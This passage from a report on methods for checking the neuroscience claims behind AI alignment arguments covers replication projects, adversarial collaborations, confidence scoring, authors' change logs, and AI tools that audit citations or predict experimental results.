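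Few blog posts justify interviews or a survey, because most borrowed findings need only a specialist to check the description of an experiment, which may take half an hour. Interviews or a survey make sense for claims that many arguments share. Learning from scratch is a good candidate because Byrnes, Pope and Turner all use it. For a few thousand dollars plus the researchers' time, a survey like the one Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues ran could show whether neuroscientists are as divided as Byrnes suspects, but not which side is right.

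## Replication, published corrections and other checks

Checking whether neuroscientists are right about a finding requires new data, not just a survey of their opinions. In 2017 Gopal Sarma, Nick Hay and Adam Safron proposed that people concerned with AI safety should organise replications of the research behind theories of human values. Their paper, *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, builds on Sarma and Hay's earlier idea of giving an AI system an initial guess about human values. If the guess comes from psychology and neuroscience, mistakes in those fields will end up in the system. Replication projects had already reported very low success rates in several sciences, and the three researchers suspected that the problem was wider because academics in different fields face similar incentives.

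Nobody can repeat every experiment, so they wanted to start with linchpin findings, on which many other claims depend. Their main candidates came from theories of emotion. Panksepp, whose list of emotional systems Sarma and Hay had used, thought that evolution built emotions into the brain. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that people largely construct their emotions through social inference, and that much of the older research is unreliable or misinterpreted. Evidence that Barrett was right would therefore have undermined Sarma and Hay's own earlier proposal. The paper also suggests examining research on meditators and theories in which a baby's dependence on its carers shapes how it learns to understand other people.

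Sarma, Hay and Safron proposed a public wiki where anyone could nominate studies. Researchers who knew the field would then debate the nominations, either freely or in a Delphi exercise, until they agreed on what to do. For disputes about interpretation, Sarma and colleagues recommended workshops and special issues of journals instead of new experiments.

No such project seems to have followed. The paper was deliberately brief and didn't name an experiment to repeat or anyone to coordinate the work. It also said little about how to choose among linchpins, which should depend partly on how uncertain each one is. Suppose a replication succeeds 90% of the time if a finding is true and 5% of the time if it is false. Someone who gave the finding an even chance would be 95% confident after a success and less than 10% confident after a failure. Someone already 95% confident would learn almost nothing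 from a success and still be 67% confident after a failure. The link between dopamine and prediction error is a linchpin, but many laboratories have already recorded it, so another replication would be a poor use of money.

### Ten laboratories record from the same place

Other groups have since run large checks of this kind for their own reasons. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups that train mice on the same task with the same equipment, trained 140 mice in seven laboratories and found that their behaviour was highly reproducible. The results could have differed between laboratories, since even the sex of the experimenter can affect how mice respond to pain or stress, according to *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice*.

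Banga, Benson and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice*, then compared recordings from neurons across ten laboratories. Each laboratory aimed the same type of probe at the same spot in the brain and recorded while a mouse reported where it saw a striped pattern. The probe's path ran through a visual area, two parts of the hippocampus and two parts of the thalamus. Of the 121 recordings, 82 remained after the researchers excluded those that were incomplete or noisy, or in which the mouse had done too few trials. The researchers called a measurement reproducible if it didn't differ systematically between laboratories, so that an analyst couldn't use it to tell where a recording came from.

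Nearly all basic measurements, such as how often neurons fired, met this standard. Measurements of what the neurons responded to met it less often. In the visual area, the share of neurons that responded when the pattern appeared differed significantly between laboratories, because all four mice in one laboratory had unusually high shares. In part of the thalamus, one laboratory found no average change in firing when the mice began to move, while another found a large and consistent change. Inaccurate probe placement was one source of variation. The probes entered the brain an average of 0.36 mm from the planned point, and several missed the thalamic targets altogether.

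These laboratories had agreed on methods for everything from surgery to data processing, so results will probably differ more between laboratories that each use their own. *Open Data In Neurophysiology* notes that analysing the collaboration's data in different ways can also change the conclusions. If a paper from one laboratory reports that 30% of the neurons in some area respond to reward, a writer should treat that figure as rough.

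Recordings from many laboratories are a good test of claims about where something happens in the brain, or how much of it there is, in the species studied, but they can't show that the result holds in people. Standardisation can also hide a result's dependence on something that every laboratory did the same way. Banga and colleagues mention a dispute over spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a phenomenon that shard theory's appendix cites as evidence of prediction. The conflicting results turned out to depend on whether the animals were pigmented or albino, which nobody had thought mattered.

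### What a random sample of experiments can show

The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2025) randomly selected experiments from Brazilian biomedical papers that used one of three common methods: a test of cell survival, a measurement of gene activity, or the elevated plus maze, in which rodents that avoid the exposed arms count as anxious. It planned three replications of each of 60 experiments. Fifty-six laboratories carried out 143 replications, and an independent committee accepted 97 of these as valid, covering 47 experiments. Between 15% and 45% of the experiments replicated, depending on which of five criteria the researchers applied. The original effects were on average about 60% larger than those in the replications.

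"Replicated" has no single meaning. Suppose the original effect was 1.0 and the replication gives 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.9. The replication succeeds if the criterion is a significant effect in the same direction, but fails if the interval must include the original estimate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports success rates from 28.6% to 74.8% for the same replications, depending on which of thirteen methods is used to judge them. A writer who says that a finding did or didn't replicate should therefore state the criterion.

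Replicating a random sample of experiments gives a starting estimate of how reliable results are when nobody has tried to repeat them. This is useful for simple existence claims, such as that some treatment makes rats less anxious. Most of the experiments in the Brazilian project weren't about the brain, though, and such a project can't show whether a particular finding that an argument depends on is true unless that finding is in the sample.

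### Rival theorists agree on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design an experiment together and write down in advance which results would count against each side. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports one such collaboration. According to global workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central role. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and places it mainly towards the back of the cortex.

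The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They scanned 120 of the participants with fMRI, measured the magnetic fields from the brains of 102, and recorded from electrodes already implanted in 34 patients. Teams committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. They used a third of the data to refine their methods and kept the rest for the final test.

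Both theories got some predictions right and others wrong. The workspace theory predicted bursts of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and when it disappeared, but the second burst was generally missing. The prefrontal cortex also held little information about which way a face was turned, although people could clearly see this. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as the person saw the picture, but they did not.

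The collaboration hasn't ended the dispute. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the researchers declined to declare either theory refuted, and supporters of the workspace theory have published their own reading of the data. Ferrante and colleagues had anticipated this. The experiment tested where and when the brain is supposed to produce consciousness, so a theorist can change those details and keep the central idea, but must then explain why a prediction their own side approved has failed. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have since published a plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

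This method works best for claims about mechanisms where two informed groups expect different results. Learning from scratch would be a good subject. Before anyone collected data, Byrnes and a critic such as Jan would have to agree on what counts as useful output from the cortex and whether a response trained by retinal waves counts as learned. Byrnes would also have to say how large an exception would make him give up the general claim. Writing down these answers would make the claim much easier to test, even if they never ran the experiment.

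### Tracing a claim and stating confidence

Most writers can't run a replication across ten laboratories, but they can check the original paper. This may take an hour and catches errors introduced in retelling, such as the sprayer in Pope's version of the salt experiment. It doesn't show whether an accurately reported result can be repeated, so writers should also search for replications and read at least one critic.

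Writers can also say how confident they are in a premise, as Turner did about whether genes can reach learned concepts. One can score such statements once the answer is known. The Brier score is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the claim turned out true and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A writer who says 0.8 scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong, while someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. "Rock-solid in my mind", Byrnes's description of part of his theory, can't receive a score.

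Few of the claims in this literature will have a clear answer soon, so predictions about them can rarely be scored. It is more useful for writers to say what evidence would change their minds, because readers can then look for it. Few readers would have guessed, for example, that a method for training artificial networks would change Turner's mind about genes.

### Byrnes's change log

Byrnes keeps a public list of changes to his series. In July 2024 he recorded that he had narrowed the set of brain regions he says learn from scratch and lowered their share of the brain from 96% to "more than 90%". The part of the brain he excludes may therefore have more than doubled, from 4% to nearly 10%. He has kept revising the series, and in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* he says he has learned more about the range of opinions on learning from scratch.

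A log like this lets someone who heard the 96% figure on a podcast in 2022 find out that Byrnes no longer uses it. It also shows whether an author ever concedes a point, which is some evidence of how they treat criticism. Few writers on either side of this debate make their revisions so easy to follow.

The log doesn't correct copies of the old number. The podcast still has it, and essays that cited the series before July 2024 may too. The log also doesn't show that the new figure is right. A good entry would include the old claim, the new claim, the evidence that prompted the change, and any later arguments that depend on the claim. Probably no later arguments depend on the exact figure in this case, but a writer who wants to use the claim about one of the regions Byrnes removed needs to know that he removed it.

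### The argument over journals

Byrnes has also posted the series as a preprint, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, which makes it easier to cite but doesn't involve journal review. Alignment writers disagree about whether such review is worth the effort.

The main argument against peer-reviewed publication on AI alignment forums is that it takes too much time. One researcher who writes about neuroscience argued that, for some people, getting results into a machine-learning conference would at least halve the research they do and share with others who work on AI risk. Blog posts are much quicker to write, and academics read them too. This researcher emails drafts and questions directly to neuroscientists, and some have replied that perhaps nobody outside their own group, apart from the referees, had ever read their paper so closely.

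Another commenter answered that publication mostly benefits other people, so authors who consider only their own interests will publish too little. Writers can easily believe they are making progress when referees would quickly point out that someone has already done the work or that the argument has gaps. The commenter also thought few people in the field contact outside experts so energetically.

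There are good arguments for both journal submission and blog posts, and the better choice depends on the claim. Referees are good at noticing missing literature and unjustified inferences, but less good at checking whether each cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. About 17% of quotations in medical journals are wrong despite review. A whole theory of brain-like AI would also be hard to place in a neuroscience journal, because few referees could judge all of it. A sensible compromise would be to submit a paper only on the evidence for the decisive premise, for example that the cortex learns from scratch, and leave the implications for AI in a blog post.

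### Can AI check the citations?

AI tools can now do part of this checking. The easiest task is checking whether a reference exists. *CiteAudit* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that looks up each reference and compares its title, authors, venue and year with outside records. Another tool, *CiteCheck* (2026), scores each citation and assigns it one of three grades. Its developers set the cut-off scores using 190 citations and tested the tool on 792 others, so they couldn't tune the cut-offs to the test citations.

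Checking whether a real paper supports a claim is harder. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises several attempts. In a 2025 study of seven language models, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. In another study, GPT-4 Turbo answered eight questions about journal articles with 86% to 98% accuracy. These models are now old, and the tasks differed, but a model usually does better when given a paper and a specific question than when it writes an answer and supplies its own references. An alignment writer could give a model the original paper and ask which species the researchers used, how many animals they studied, and which passage supports the claim, then read that passage.

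AI agents can also reanalyse data. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had language models reanalyse 180 published studies. They concluded that the models can support audits but can't replace expert judgement.

The most relevant test for neuroscience is *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, November 2026), which gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, two leading models, raw data on more than 5,000 people from a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease. In three runs, each model judged whether the data supported each of 36 published claims, contradicted it or left it undetermined. The models' code reproduced the numbers they reported in every run, but each model matched the experts' conclusions only 73.1% of the time. Without the data, Claude matched them 59.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 40.7%.

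Neither model ever labelled a supported claim as contradicted or a contradicted claim as supported. Their errors were in judging whether the evidence was strong enough. Among people with signs of both proteins linked to Alzheimer's, six of 36 developed dementia, compared with two of more than 340 people without them. GPT-6 Astra called this undetermined because there were so few cases, although its own confidence interval clearly showed a higher risk. Claude accepted a different result even though it reappeared in only 68% of resampled datasets. In one run, it accepted the result because 94% of its analyses were significant, but they all used the same participants, so they were no more independent than 55 analyses of one set of scans.

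### Can AI predict which findings are true?

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced a test called BrainBench. Each question shows two versions of a neuroscience abstract, one genuine and one with the result changed, for example from "decreases" to "increases". The models picked the genuine version about 81% of the time and human experts about 63%. The models were more often right when they were more confident. Each of the 171 experts saw only a few abstracts, often outside their own speciality, which put them at a disadvantage.

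BrainBench tests whether a model can predict the results researchers reported, not whether those results are true. Before 2016, a model trained on the literature on newborns would probably have predicted that babies copy adults' facial gestures, and that prediction would have matched most published abstracts.

Later tests are harder. *SciPredict* (2026) has 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Some models did better than the human experts, but the models' accuracy was about 20% whether or not they were confident. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested whether models could predict if particular scientific advances would occur, and their answers were close to chance.

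The best performance measured by late 2026 at predicting unseen laboratory results comes from Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*. They gave AI agents the full description of an experiment, a computer, web access and up to eight hours, and asked them to rank the conditions by outcome. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing averages 0. On the 100 public tasks, the best of thirteen set-ups scored 0.478. On 16 tasks from unpublished experiments, twelve of the thirteen did significantly better than chance. The tasks cover chemistry, materials, biology and medicine, with no separate category for neuroscience.

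The agents' rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measurements, so asking several models helps less than one might hope. As a rough calculation, the average of n equally good predictions, each with a correlation r with the truth and c with one another, has this correlation with the truth:

r / √((1 + (n − 1)c) / n)

With r = 0.33, c = 0.52 and n = 13, the result is 0.44. If the agents had agreed with one another only as much as their accuracy required (c = 0.33² ≈ 0.11), the result would have been 0.78.

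In a public competition, teams entered automated methods that estimated the probability that each published claim would replicate. The claims came from the social and behavioural sciences in the first two rounds and from research on health behaviour in the third. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* says that practical use would require Brier scores consistently below 0.20.

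| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams that beat a constant guess of 0.5 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Replication rate among the fifth of claims rated most likely to replicate | 4 points above the bottom fifth | About 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate among the fifth rated least likely | | About 33% | 29% |

The prediction methods separate strong claims from weak ones to some extent. But *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, from the Center for Open Science, shows that they were overconfident on a new kind of research, where only 46% of claims replicated, and neuroscience would also be a new field for them. In April 2026, before the final round, Andrew Tyner of the Center for Open Science told The New York Times (2026) that such predictions were "still not that impressive". For now, a low score is a good reason to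 look at a finding more closely, but the scores can't replace replication.

### Matching the check to the claim

The table, which is this report's own synthesis, lists the minimum a writer should do before relying on each kind of claim and applies these standards to shard theory's three assumptions. The first row covers findings that only illustrate a point. The other rows cover decisive premises, for which the writer should also state a confidence level and keep a change log.

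The claim that the brain does reinforcement learning is strictly a claim about mechanism, but Pope and Turner state it so generally that it needs little more evidence than an existence claim. A more specific version, such as the claim that reward strengthens thoughts about absent things, needs the evidence listed in the table's row for mechanisms.

| Kind of claim | Least check | Example or assumption | What the check involves |
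|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration only | Read the primary study | The salt-starved rats | Confirm what the rats did, and when |
| Existence, or a very general mechanism | Find the primary studies and at least one independent replication | The brain does reinforcement learning "in some fashion" | Cite the recordings and stimulation experiments, including the recordings in patients; no new experiment |
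| Specific mechanism | Find experiments that intervene on the mechanism, from more than one laboratory; if experts disagree, get both sides to agree on a test | The brain learns by predicting its senses | Look for experiments that change the prediction error and measure whether learning changes |
| Place or quantity | Find measurements of each region from several laboratories, and evidence that they apply to humans | The cortex starts with roughly random local wiring | Compare local wiring across cortical areas before sensory experience, after agreeing what would count as non-random |
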